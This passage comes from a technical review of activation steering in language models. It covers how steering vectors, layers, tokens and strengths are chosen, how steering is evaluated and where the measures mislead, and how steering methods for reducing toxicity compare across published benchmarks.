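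In Xenos and colleagues' comparison, a PCA baseline outperformed the difference of means on AxBench concepts, scoring 0.49 against 0.41 in Qwen3-8B and 0.53 against 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B. The PCA baseline could use several components, which may explain some of its advantage, and it did worse on personality traits in Gemma. The difference of means is still the best method to try first.

Gradient descent works on the output directly, by making the positive example responses more probable:

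*maximise Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, with v added)*

Wu and colleagues had only 144 examples per concept, and the plain learned vector came last. Their own method, which trains one vector to both detect and produce the concept, did far better than any other steering vector, though prompting scored higher, at 0.89. Learned vectors can therefore be much stronger than averaged ones, but their strength depends heavily on the training objective. Each new behaviour also needs its own training run.

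Mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation for ordinary text when a behaviour has no clear opposite, can also help a model perform simple tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues tested it in GPT-J on six such tasks, including naming a country's capital. At layer 15, steering with the average activation for task examples gave 29.2% accuracy, and mean-centring raised this to 45.7%. It didn't help at some other layers.

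Toxicity, refusal and politeness all have usable opposites, so the difference of means is the natural choice. A probe is more useful for detecting when to steer. PCA is worth considering when the examples have no reliable labels. A learned vector is worth considering when averages have failed and there is enough data and computing power to train one.

### Choosing the layer

The best layer is usually near the middle of the network. Im and Li found that the effect increased until about layer 13 of 32 and then declined. They also tried reading activations from the attention and MLP outputs separately, but the residual stream tended to work best. Marshall and colleagues also found their best layers near the midpoint, while poor choices of layer had no effect or produced nonsense.

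"Near the middle" covers a fairly wide range, though. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that tests steering under difficult conditions, selected layer 14 of 40 in Llama-2-13B and layer 17 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which are 35% and 61% of the way through. Steering too deep in the model can work less well. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, moving the difference of means from layer 20 to layer 31 halved its score from 0.32 to 0.16.

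Testing every layer at several strengths is slow, since each setting needs its own generated texts and someone or something to score them. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank the layers first, using a number called the discriminability index, *d′*. It takes the projections of the contrast examples onto the steering vector and divides the gap between the two group averages by the spread within the groups:

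*d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))*

In the worked example, the toxic projections are 3 and 5, and the non-toxic ones are 0 and 2. The averages differ by 3 and each variance is 1, so *d′* is 3. Calculating it takes almost no compute because the activations are already on disk.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including sycophancy, in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Trying only the three layers with the highest *d′* took 15 runs and, in multiple-choice tests, recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. Using only the top layer recovered 83%. With 50 test questions per behaviour, one answer changes accuracy by 0.02, so small differences between layers are weak evidence that one is better.

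A layer can have a high *d′* even if a confound, rather than the intended difference, separates the groups. The index can therefore help in choosing a layer, but not in judging whether the contrast set is sound.

### Choosing the tokens

Researchers separately choose the token at which to read activations from the examples and the tokens at which to add the vector during generation.

For prompts without answers, such as harmful and harmless requests, researchers usually take activations at the last token of the chat template, where the model is about to begin its reply. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a candidate vector at each of the last five tokens in every layer, for 160 candidates in a 32-layer model. It scores them without using generated text, partly by how closely the activations for harmless requests, with the vector added, resemble those for harmful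 requests without it. Selecting without generated text avoids a common error of keyword counts, which can mistake "I can do that!" for a refusal because many refusals begin with "I".

When the examples include full responses, there are more options. Hundia and colleagues compared three. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the response, took the last token of the response alone, or took the last token of the prompt after a system prompt had asked for the behaviour or its opposite. They scored the steered text from 0 to 1. Averaging their published scores for the best layer over all 15 combinations of model and behaviour gives these results:

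| Where the activations come from | Average score at the best layer | Median share of the best improvement from the top three layers by *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 0.89 | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.95 | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 90% |

The last token of a response is clearly the worst place to read activations. Reading at the prompt token gave slightly stronger steering than averaging over the response, but the top-ranked layer could be a poor choice. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, that layer scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. The prompt-token vector also comes from opposite instructions, so it includes whatever else those instructions imply. Averaging over the response is therefore the safer default for politeness, where the tone runs through the whole answer.

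Jorgensen and colleagues added the vector only at the final token, Marshall and colleagues edited every token, and CAA steers the tokens after the user's instruction. Steering every token changes how the model processes the request, which could make it misinterpret a harmless question. Starting after the instruction changes only the reply. Both approaches must include the last token of the prompt, because the model uses its activation to predict the first word of the answer.

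### Choosing the strength

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the model and the length of the vector. Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 60 to change the genre of stories in GPT-2 Small and 3 to do so in Llama-2 7B. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, the best strength for CAA was 1, while for PCA and probe vectors it was 20 in most models but 2 in Gemma-7B. PCA normally returns a vector of length 1, whereas a CAA vector keeps its natural length, so a strength of 20 for PCA isn't necessarily 20 times as much steering as a strength of 1 for CAA.

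The length of the activations matters just as much. Most modern models rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention or MLP step, so a steering vector's effect on that step depends on how far it has turned the activation. Adding (0, 3) to an activation of (3, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding the same vector to (30, 0) turns it by only about 6. Vu and Nguyen note in *Angular Steering* (2025) that activations also differ in length between layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream. So a strength of 5 at layer 10 isn't equivalent to a strength of 5 at layer 25 in the same model.

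A more comparable number is the size of the change relative to the activation:

*relative strength = |a|·‖v‖ / average ‖h‖*

If the vector has length 3, the strength is 2 and the activations at that layer have an average length of 60, the relative strength is 0.1. Xenos and colleagues set relative strengths, as multiples of each token's own activation length. Wu and colleagues instead scale by the largest projection that the concept reaches in a set of test texts. Vu and Nguyen avoid the problem by rotating the activation through a chosen angle, which leaves its length unchanged.

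None of these scales shows in advance which strength is best. As Wu and colleagues increased the strength, every method's answers became less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept also became less noticeable beyond a certain point. The search should therefore include strengths that are clearly too high, so that the best one found isn't just the largest one tested.

### A selection rule with a KL filter

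In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering's intended and unintended effects, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) choose the layer and strength with a rule simple enough to copy. They try every second layer from 25% to 80% of the way through the model, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. For a 32-layer model, that is about nine layers and seven strengths, or 63 settings, including the unsteered ones. They discard any setting that disturbs the model too much on ordinary prompts, then keep the remaining setting that performs best on validation examples.

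They measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes. If *P(x)* is the unsteered model's probability that the next token is *x*, and *Q(x)* is the steered model's, then

*KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))*

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows quickly when steering makes a likely token improbable.

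Siu and colleagues reject a setting if the divergence, averaged over everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection, is above 0.1, a limit they took from Arditi's work on refusal. If the unsteered model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and steering changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.09 with natural logarithms, which is within the limit. A change to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.22, which is above it.

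The filter takes little compute because it needs only one prediction per prompt. But it checks only the first token of the answer, so it misses a reply that starts normally and becomes incoherent 50 tokens later. It also averages over prompts, so it can miss rare failures. If the prediction stays the same on 95 of 100 prompts and the divergence is 1.5 on each of the other five, the average is 0.075 and the setting passes.

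The filter is also based on the assumption that steering should not change responses to ordinary prompts. That is reasonable for refusal, which should appear only when a request warrants it. But politeness steering may be meant to change every answer, so a model that now begins with "Certainly" or "Thank you for asking" could fail the test because the steering worked. A fluency check suits such steering better. Hundia and colleagues accept a setting only if a language model judges more than 28 of 32 steered responses to be at least reasonably fluent.

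Testing too narrow a range of strengths can also make a method seem weak. Siu and colleagues normalise their vectors, so a strength of 3 adds a vector of length 3, which may be tiny next to the activations of some models. The strength of 20 that *FaithSteer-BENCH* chose for most of its PCA vectors would be far outside their range. When a method seems weak in such a grid search, it is worth checking whether its best setting was at the edge of the grid.

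The selected setting will look slightly better on the validation examples than it really is, because the search favors settings that scored well by chance. This bias grows as one tries more settings or uses fewer examples. Siu and colleagues use 40% of each dataset to compute the vector and 10% to select the setting, which leaves half of the data unused until the final test.

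## Measuring whether the steering worked

The final test has to show that the steered text has more of the target behaviour, that it still reads well, and that the model can still do its other work. A model can score very well on one of these and very badly on the others. For example, a model that answers every question with "thank you, thank you, thank you" can score as extremely polite on some measures.

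### What a sound test reports

For fluency, researchers use perplexity or a coherence judge, a second language model that reads the output and rates it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))*

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Researchers can have the unsteered model score text written by the steered model, or have the steered model score a fixed text. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) had steered Llama 3 8B score the unsteered model's answers. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity got worse on almost every topic.

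Researchers usually check general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from school and professional subjects. MMLU scores and a judge's coherence ratings can differ on which model steering harms more. When Hao and colleagues raised the steering strength, coherence fell much faster in the 8-billion-parameter Llama than in the 70-billion one, but at a strength of 2 the larger model lost more of its MMLU score. With vectors computed from a single pair of examples, the larger model's score fell by 60% and the smaller model's by 31%. With 89 pairs, the larger model still lost 8%, while the smaller one lost nothing.

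Researchers should report all of these scores at several strengths, because a single strength can make a method look much better or worse than it is. On multiple-choice questions, the same vectors increased the target behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, and reduced it at higher strengths. Testing only at a strength of 4 would have shown steering increasing the behaviour in the larger model but reducing it in the smaller one.

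Heyman and Vandeputte avoid this problem by comparing methods at equal coherence. They search for the steering strength at which a judge's coherence rating reaches a chosen level, and measure the target behaviour there. In Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three personality traits, a difference-of-means vector scored 46.1 out of 100 for the trait when coherence was allowed to fall to 80. When the vector had to match the coherence of a prompt, it scored 28.9, while the prompt scored 91.5.

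### How the measures mislead

A toxicity classifier may give incoherent text a low score because the text contains no signs of abuse. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in models that generate protein sequences, where "toxic" means poisonous. Steering could lower the classifier's score by making the sequences nonsensical, without producing a usable protein. As a safeguard, which would also work for text, they generate 300 sequences, keep the 200 that are most probable under the original model, and run the classifier only on those.

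A perplexity filter favours repetitive text. Once a model has started to loop, it may give each next token a probability of 0.95, for a perplexity of 1.05, far lower than that of good prose. Measuring the share of word pairs in a text that are distinct can detect the loop. Successful steering can also raise perplexity. When Hao and colleagues steered a model toward French, perplexity fell most on a French text and rose most on a Dutch one, which is roughly the desired result.

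The simplest refusal detectors search a reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". They would count "I'm sorry to hear that. Here's how to fix it" as a refusal and miss "That's a question for your doctor". They also count gibberish as compliance because it contains none of the phrases, so a broken model can have a higher measured rate of harmful compliance. A judge model that reads both the request and the reply makes fewer of these mistakes if its options include "nonsense" as well as "refused" and "answered".

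Politeness needs a judge too, and the judge's likely error is to confuse politeness with warmth. "We regret that we cannot accept returns after 30 days" is polite but cold, while "Ha, love it, you're a star!" is warm but not especially polite. A judge with a single scale from rude to nice may well rate the second higher, so a vector for friendliness would be mistaken for one for politeness. It helps to score warmth separately and to test the judge on cases like these before the experiment. Researchers should also compare the judge's ratings with people's. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a panel of three judges on 180 responses and found a correlation of 0.93 with human scores, though for other behaviours.

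They mainly studied a quicker measure, the probability that a steered model assigns to an answer letter. They computed CAA vectors from questions about social norms in which A always stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". Then they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. With the original lettering, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer by 4.63 relative to the answer it was steering away from. Under five other letterings, the original letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13. The change for the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so in the worst case the vectors steered the models away from the intended answer.

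On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning rather than the letters, and one of the four models' vectors also tended to follow the meaning on the social norms. Where the vectors followed the letters, a component with only 15% of their squared length accounted for 96% of the effect, but removing it did not make them follow the meaning any better.

Gao and colleagues also compared letter scores with free text, using the published CAA vectors for Llama 2. The refusal vector greatly increased the score of the refusing letter, but the models' open-ended answers were no more likely to show refusal. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the letter score but made the written answers clearly more sycophantic. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) had already found that CAA made a model more corrigible in multiple-choice questions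 but not in open-ended ones. Letter probabilities are therefore good enough for a first pass over layers and strengths, but the final test has to use text that the model writes.

### Random vectors, reversed signs and prompts

Adding any vector disturbs a model to some extent, so researchers need to know how much of the effect comes from the particular direction. The basic control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. Gao and colleagues average the effects of five random vectors and subtract that average from the effect of the steering vector.

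This control is easy to beat because a random vector barely overlaps with any direction the model uses. In a space with 4,096 axes, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter controls. The first is a random direction within the space spanned by the eight principal components along which the activations vary most. The second flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which keeps the examples but scrambles their labels.

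*SteerCheck* cautions that a sign-flipped control may still resemble the real steering vector, even though sign-flipping looks like the most rigorous control. If every pair had exactly the same difference, flipping signs could only shrink or reverse the average, so rescaling the control to equal length would produce the steering vector itself or its opposite. One should check the cosine similarity between the two vectors before concluding anything from a small gap between their effects.

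Reversing the sign of the steering strength is a check that takes no extra work. Subtracting a vector that controls politeness should make the text ruder. If adding and subtracting the vector both lower the politeness score, the vector is disturbing the model rather than controlling it. Fernández Burda and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their protein models. Adding a toxicity vector and removing the activations' projection along it both lowered predicted toxicity, and both made the sequences less like natural proteins.

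The sign test only makes sense at moderate steering strengths, since a large enough push in any direction ruins the text. It also needs prompts on which the score can both rise and fall. If the unsteered model is never toxic on the chosen prompts, subtracting a toxicity vector can't lower its toxicity score.

Reversing the steering direction can also help explain side effects. Yang and colleagues, who built the evaluation suite SteerScope, noticed that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they came from the direction itself rather than from just any small disturbance.

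In practice, the most important control is a good prompt, because anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. Yang and colleagues tested a fixed instruction to include a concept against prompts that a language model wrote for each concept. The tailored prompts produced more of the concept and reduced the answers' relevance only about a third as much. A paper that compares steering with a single hastily written instruction may therefore overstate steering's advantage.

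### AxBench and the gap with prompting

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale. Its 500 concepts come from lists of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate components. The concepts tend to be narrow, such as "terms related to apple trees".

For each concept, the model answers ten everyday instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five instructions serve to choose the strength, and the other five to test it. A judge model rates the concept, relevance and fluency of every answer separately from 0 to 2, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

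*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)*

AxBench gives an answer a score of 0 if any of its ratings is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, even though its ordinary average is 1.33. Gibberish that repeatedly mentions apple trees scores 0, and so does an excellent answer that never mentions them.

Prompting scored an average of 0.89 across two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, while the difference of means scored 0.24. Prompting beat every steering vector in both models. The smallest gap between prompting and another method was at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that edits activations, scored 0.701 and prompting scored 0.698. The difference of means scored low even though it detected the same concepts very well.

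Since then, several groups have trained interventions specifically to close the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which trains a vector to make responses with the concept more probable than plain ones, and to do the reverse when the model's projection along the vector is removed. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network that produces a steering vector from a description of the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte train a method called A-PSR to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, with a separate strength for each token at every layer. These are the scores on AxBench's layer-20 concepts:

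| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| AxBench's own trained vector | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| RePS vector | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| A-PSR | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports held-out scores of 1.015 and 1.113 for FLAS, which moves each activation in several small learned steps instead of adding one fixed vector. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by their effect on the output can also help, and nearly tripled their AxBench scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025).

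Some steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench, but they all need training and are very different from a difference of means. A single RePS vector still did worse than prompting in larger models, scoring 1.27 in Gemma-3-27B compared with 1.55 for prompting.

AxBench's score covers only the concept, relevance and fluency, and even within those a win can hide a loss. Yang and colleagues published the parts separately for Gemma-2-2B. All the numbers are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2, for 50 concepts and English prompts:

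| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR's answers express the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt's, but they are much less relevant to the question. Steering with the difference of means loses almost as much in relevance and fluency as it gains in concept expression.

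SteerScope also measures language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and how the model handles harmful requests. Yang and colleagues averaged 11 measures of side effects and plotted the result against concept expression for methods at a range of strengths. No activation steering method expressed more of the concept than the tailored prompt without also causing more side effects in either Gemma model. The average gives every measure equal weight, which few users would choose, and some steering methods did beat the prompt on particular abilities. But a better AxBench score is no longer enough to show that steering is better than prompting.

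### Steering free-form summaries

AxBench tests narrow concepts, whereas toxicity and politeness can affect a whole text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) is a closer comparison. The researchers steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each target, they computed a difference of means from 100 contrast pairs and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

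Topic, sentiment and readability moved in the intended direction. Toxicity hardly rose until the steering strength reached about 2, and above that the models often repeated toxic words over and over. A classifier can easily count this repetition as a success.

Braun and colleagues measured summary quality by perplexity, the number of distinct word pairs, and similarity to reference summaries. When they steered sentiment in Llama 8B, similarity was steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. When they steered toxicity, it was already falling quickly above 1. Past a strength of 2 in either direction, summaries became substantially worse in every model, though they declined less in larger models.

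As steering strength increased, the summaries became inaccurate before they became repetitive. Models steered toward positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article, and those steered toward negative sentiment added bad ones. Readability steering caused fewer inventions, presumably because simplifying a sentence doesn't require changing what happened. Perplexity is unlikely to detect invented events, so a test of steered summaries has to check them against the source.

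Prompting worked less well here than on AxBench. In Llama 1B, the smallest Llama tested, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. But prompting was better than steering at making the text more complex, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. In larger models the two methods were about equally strong.

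The difference of means may have done so much better in this study because sentiment and readability are broad properties, whereas an apple tree has to be mentioned at a suitable point in an answer. Other possible reasons are that a 1-billion-parameter model is not very good at following instructions and that the prompts were short additions to a standard request. Politeness is also a broad property, so the summaries are probably a better guide to it than AxBench.

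Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. The combination also did more damage at high strengths, so Braun and colleagues recommend it only at moderate strengths.

Heyman and Vandeputte found something similar when they tested whether models followed formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, adding a trained single-layer intervention to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no change in coherence. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

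## Steering away from toxic text

Braun and colleagues steered their summaries in both directions, but most work on toxicity aims only to stop a model from continuing abusive text in the same vein. Researchers have largely settled on one experiment to test this. Steering does well in it, though the size of the effect depends on what counts as toxic and on how strongly the researchers applied each method.

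### The standard experiment

The model is given sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and has to continue them. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a typical version of this test in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, using 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. They scored the continuations with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, and also had Llama3-8B-Instruct judge them.

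They also checked for damage by measuring the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 fixed sentences from Wikipedia and its accuracy on MMLU, with five solved questions in each prompt. As a further check, they used a separate model, Mistral-7B, to measure the perplexity of the steered model's continuations.

Even without steering, the classifier flagged only 4.2% of Gemma2-2B's continuations as toxic, or about 42 in 1,000. The best methods reduce this to about five, a count that varies by about two between samples by chance alone. Small differences between good methods therefore mean little unless they persist over many runs.

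### Early results

In 2023, Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments from the Jigsaw collection. They compared their mean-centred "loving" vector with activation addition, using Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Both made the continuations less toxic, but the mean-centred vector reduced toxicity more. The loving vector did worse without centring.

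The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly weak. For each method, Jorgensen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the least toxic text, and they scored the text for toxicity and sentiment but not for fluency. This can favour settings that make the text less coherent. The toxicity classifier was also trained on Jigsaw comments, the same kind of text it scored in this test.

### Mapping one distribution onto another

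Adding the difference of means slides the whole cloud of toxic activations along until its centre sits on the centre of the non-toxic cloud. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best way to turn one cloud into another while moving the points as little as possible. If both clouds are bell-shaped (Gaussian) and have the same spread, the best way is exactly this slide. If their spreads differ, the points also have to move closer together or further apart. Along one axis, with averages *m* and spreads *s*, the rule is

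*h′ = m(non-toxic) + [s(non-toxic) / s(toxic)] · (h − m(toxic))*

Suppose toxic activations have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and non-toxic ones have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A very toxic activation of 8 is two standard deviations above the toxic average. Subtracting the difference between the averages moves it to 5, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic average, so the text is probably still abusive. The transport rule moves it to 3, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic average.

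Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) built two steering methods on this idea, which they called activation transport. Mean-AcT only shifts the activations, while Linear-AcT also adjusts their spread. Both have a version that computes the vectors one layer at a time. This version steers the toxic examples at the first layer, runs them on to the second, and computes the next vector from the resulting activations. Each vector then corrects only the difference left by the earlier ones. If all the vectors were computed from the unsteered model, later layers would correct differences that earlier layers had already removed.

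These are some of the results that Nguyen and colleagues report, averaged over ten runs. The first two columns for each model give the percentage of toxic continuations:

| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Gemma2-2B, MMLU | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge | Llama3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 15.00 | 65.3 |
| Activation addition | 3.96 | 13.43 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 15.73 | 65.5 |
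| CAA | 1.20 | 5.35 | 51.7 | 1.82 | 6.70 | 64.3 |
| Mean-AcT, all layers at once | 1.12 | 5.20 | 51.7 | 1.78 | 6.56 | 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68 | 3.23 | 51.8 | 1.21 | 5.09 | 64.2 |
| Linear-AcT, layer by layer | 1.00 | 4.13 | 51.5 | 1.68 | 6.47 | 64.5 |
| PID steering | 0.51 | 2.90 | 51.3 | 0.72 | 4.36 | 64.5 |

Steering with a plain difference of means over many examples (CAA) removes more than half of the toxic continuations by either count and lowers the MMLU score by about one point. Working layer by layer removes about a third of the remaining toxic continuations in these two models. Linear-AcT, which also adjusts the spread, did worse than Mean-AcT when both worked layer by layer.

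The judge labelled about three times as many continuations toxic as the classifier did before steering, and about six times as many after the strongest steering. PID steering therefore cut toxicity eightfold according to the classifier, but only 4.6-fold in Gemma and 3.4-fold in Llama according to the judge. Steering may be better at removing the swearwords that classifiers rely on than at removing hostility. The two measures can also rank methods differently. In Gemma, the classifier labelled 0.74% of continuations toxic with inference-time intervention, an older method, and 1.20% with CAA, while the judge found no difference.

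### Feedback across layers

Nguyen and colleagues introduced PID steering, which borrows from the controllers that keep an oven at a set temperature or a car at a set speed. A heater that responds only to the current gap in temperature settles a little below its target, because it produces heat only while there is a gap. They argue that steering with the difference of means has the same flaw, because each layer adds disturbances that a correction proportional to the current difference never fully removes.

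A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adds two terms. If *r* is the difference of means that remains at layer *k*, the steering vector there is

*u(k) = P·r(k) + I·[sum of r over earlier layers] + D·[r(k) − r(k−1)]*

where *P*, *I* and *D* are fixed weights. The sum keeps growing as long as a difference persists, so even a small leftover eventually gets a strong push. That can push the activations too far, and the last term counteracts this by responding to how fast the difference is changing. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, part of the original difference survived all the layers when only the first term was active. Adding the sum removed it after a large overshoot, and the last term made the overshoot smaller.

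PID steering had the lowest toxicity on both models. In Gemma, the toxicity measured by the classifier was 0.17 percentage points lower than with layer-by-layer Mean-AcT, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.21 between runs. In Llama, the difference was more convincing, at 0.49 points. PID steering also raised Gemma's perplexity on Wikipedia from 13.98 to 15.22, slightly more than most of the other methods did.

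PID steering uses feedback only while computing its vectors. As Skifstad and colleagues point out, it then adds the same vectors regardless of what the model is writing.

### Steering with a local linear model of each layer

Skifstad and colleagues' own method, A-LQR (April 2026), measures each activation as the model runs and corrects it by as much as it needs. It works in four steps:

1. At each layer, compute the direction *v* from toxic to non-toxic activations, scaled to length 1, and set a target *b* for the projection along it.
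2. Approximate the layer by a matrix that gives the change in its output for a small change in its input.
3. Use these matrices to plan corrections that keep the projections close to their targets without being larger than necessary. The standard tool for this is the linear quadratic regulator, the "LQR" in the name. It yields a matrix *K* for each layer.
4. During generation, add *u = (b − h·v)·K·v* to each layer's activation *h* at the latest token.

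An activation already at its target gets no correction. Without *K*, step 4 would reset the projection to a chosen value, much like Marshall and colleagues' affine steering of refusal. The matrix *K* adjusts the correction to account for how later layers will change it.

Computing new matrices for every token would be far too slow, so the method reuses one set for all texts. That works only if a layer responds similarly to different inputs. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 such matrices per layer in Gemma-2-2B on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was around 0.8 in early and late layers but reached only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore weakest in the layers where steering usually works best, although measuring each activation lets the method correct some of its errors.

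Here are the percentage of toxic continuations, by a RoBERTa classifier, and the MMLU score for three of the models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 (MMLU 54.5) | 5.14 (66.0) | 3.26 (79.4) |
| Activation addition | 1.10 (35.8) | 0.56 (47.8) | 0.16 (61.2) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 (54.6) | 0.72 (66.1) | 3.64 (78.5) |
| Linear-AcT | 0.92 (54.4) | 1.04 (67.0) | 0.78 (79.0) |
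| PID steering | 0.86 (54.0) | 0.70 (66.8) | 3.52 (78.5) |
| PID with live measurement | 0.80 (53.2) | 0.66 (65.8) | 0.60 (78.6) |
| A-LQR | 0.18 (53.6) | 0.12 (67.1) | 0.12 (78.5) |

A-LQR left only one or two toxic continuations per thousand in these models, and about two in Qwen2.5-32B. The smallest model, Gemma, became less fluent. Its perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26, the highest of any method on that model, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose only from 8.30 to 9.01. Only one judge scored the continuations in this comparison, so the true number of hostile ones may be several times higher, as it was in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

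Several results disagree with the earlier table. PID steering no longer beats Mean-AcT in Gemma, and neither method works in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the steered model was slightly more toxic than the unsteered one. Skifstad and colleagues reduced toxicity in Qwen-2.5-14B to 0.60% with a modified PID that measures activations during generation. This version also used their targets, so the improvement can't be attributed to the live measurement alone, but live measurement seems to matter at least as much as the choice of controller.

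Activation addition's results differed most between the two experiments. It had almost no effect in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but in Skifstad and colleagues' it removed most of the toxicity and lowered MMLU scores by about 18 points in each model, probably because the steering was stronger. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for low toxicity and varied wording, and left MMLU out of the tuning so that it could reveal overfitting. The variety of word pairs fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 in Gemma, so that measure alone would not have revealed the damage.

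### Does one direction cover every kind of toxicity?

Insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity all count as toxic, but a model may not represent them all along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and insults raise the first while threats raise the second. Insulting texts average (4, 0) and their harmless counterparts (1, 0), while threatening texts average (0, 4) and their counterparts (0, 1). With equally many texts of each kind, the harmless mean minus the toxic mean is (−1.5, −1.5). Adding this to an insult at (4, 0) gives (2.5, −1.5), which removes only half of the excess in the first number and lowers the second, which was already at its harmless value.

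*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using several local directions. Its method, CHaRS, clusters the toxic and neutral activations separately, uses optimal transport to match clusters that lie close together, and computes a vector for each match. A new activation receives a weighted average of these vectors, with the most weight on those from the nearest toxic clusters. In the invented example, an insult would get a vector close to (−3, 0) and land near (1, 0).

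In tests on three models, CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT did. According to a Llama judge, 14.6% of Llama3-8B's continuations were toxic without steering, 7.7% with Linear-AcT and 4.8% with CHaRS. In Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 10.3%, 6.1% and 5.0%, and in Gemma2-2B they were 10.8%, 4.6% and 3.6%. MMLU scores fell about a point more with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in Gemma, and the difference was smaller in the other two models. A CHaRS variant that keeps only the main ways in which the local vectors differ reduced toxicity slightly further, according to the same judge.

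These results suggest that a single direction misses something, but they don't show that it misses a particular kind of toxicity. Abdullaev and colleagues' examples of cluster contents come from harmful instructions, not toxic comments, and using more clusters did not steadily improve results on a refusal task. The toxicity tests also compared CHaRS only with Linear-AcT, which the simpler layer-by-layer Mean-AcT had beaten in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. CHaRS and PID steering can't be compared across the two papers, because the classifier flagged 2.9% of unsteered Gemma2-2B's continuations in one and 4.2% in the other.

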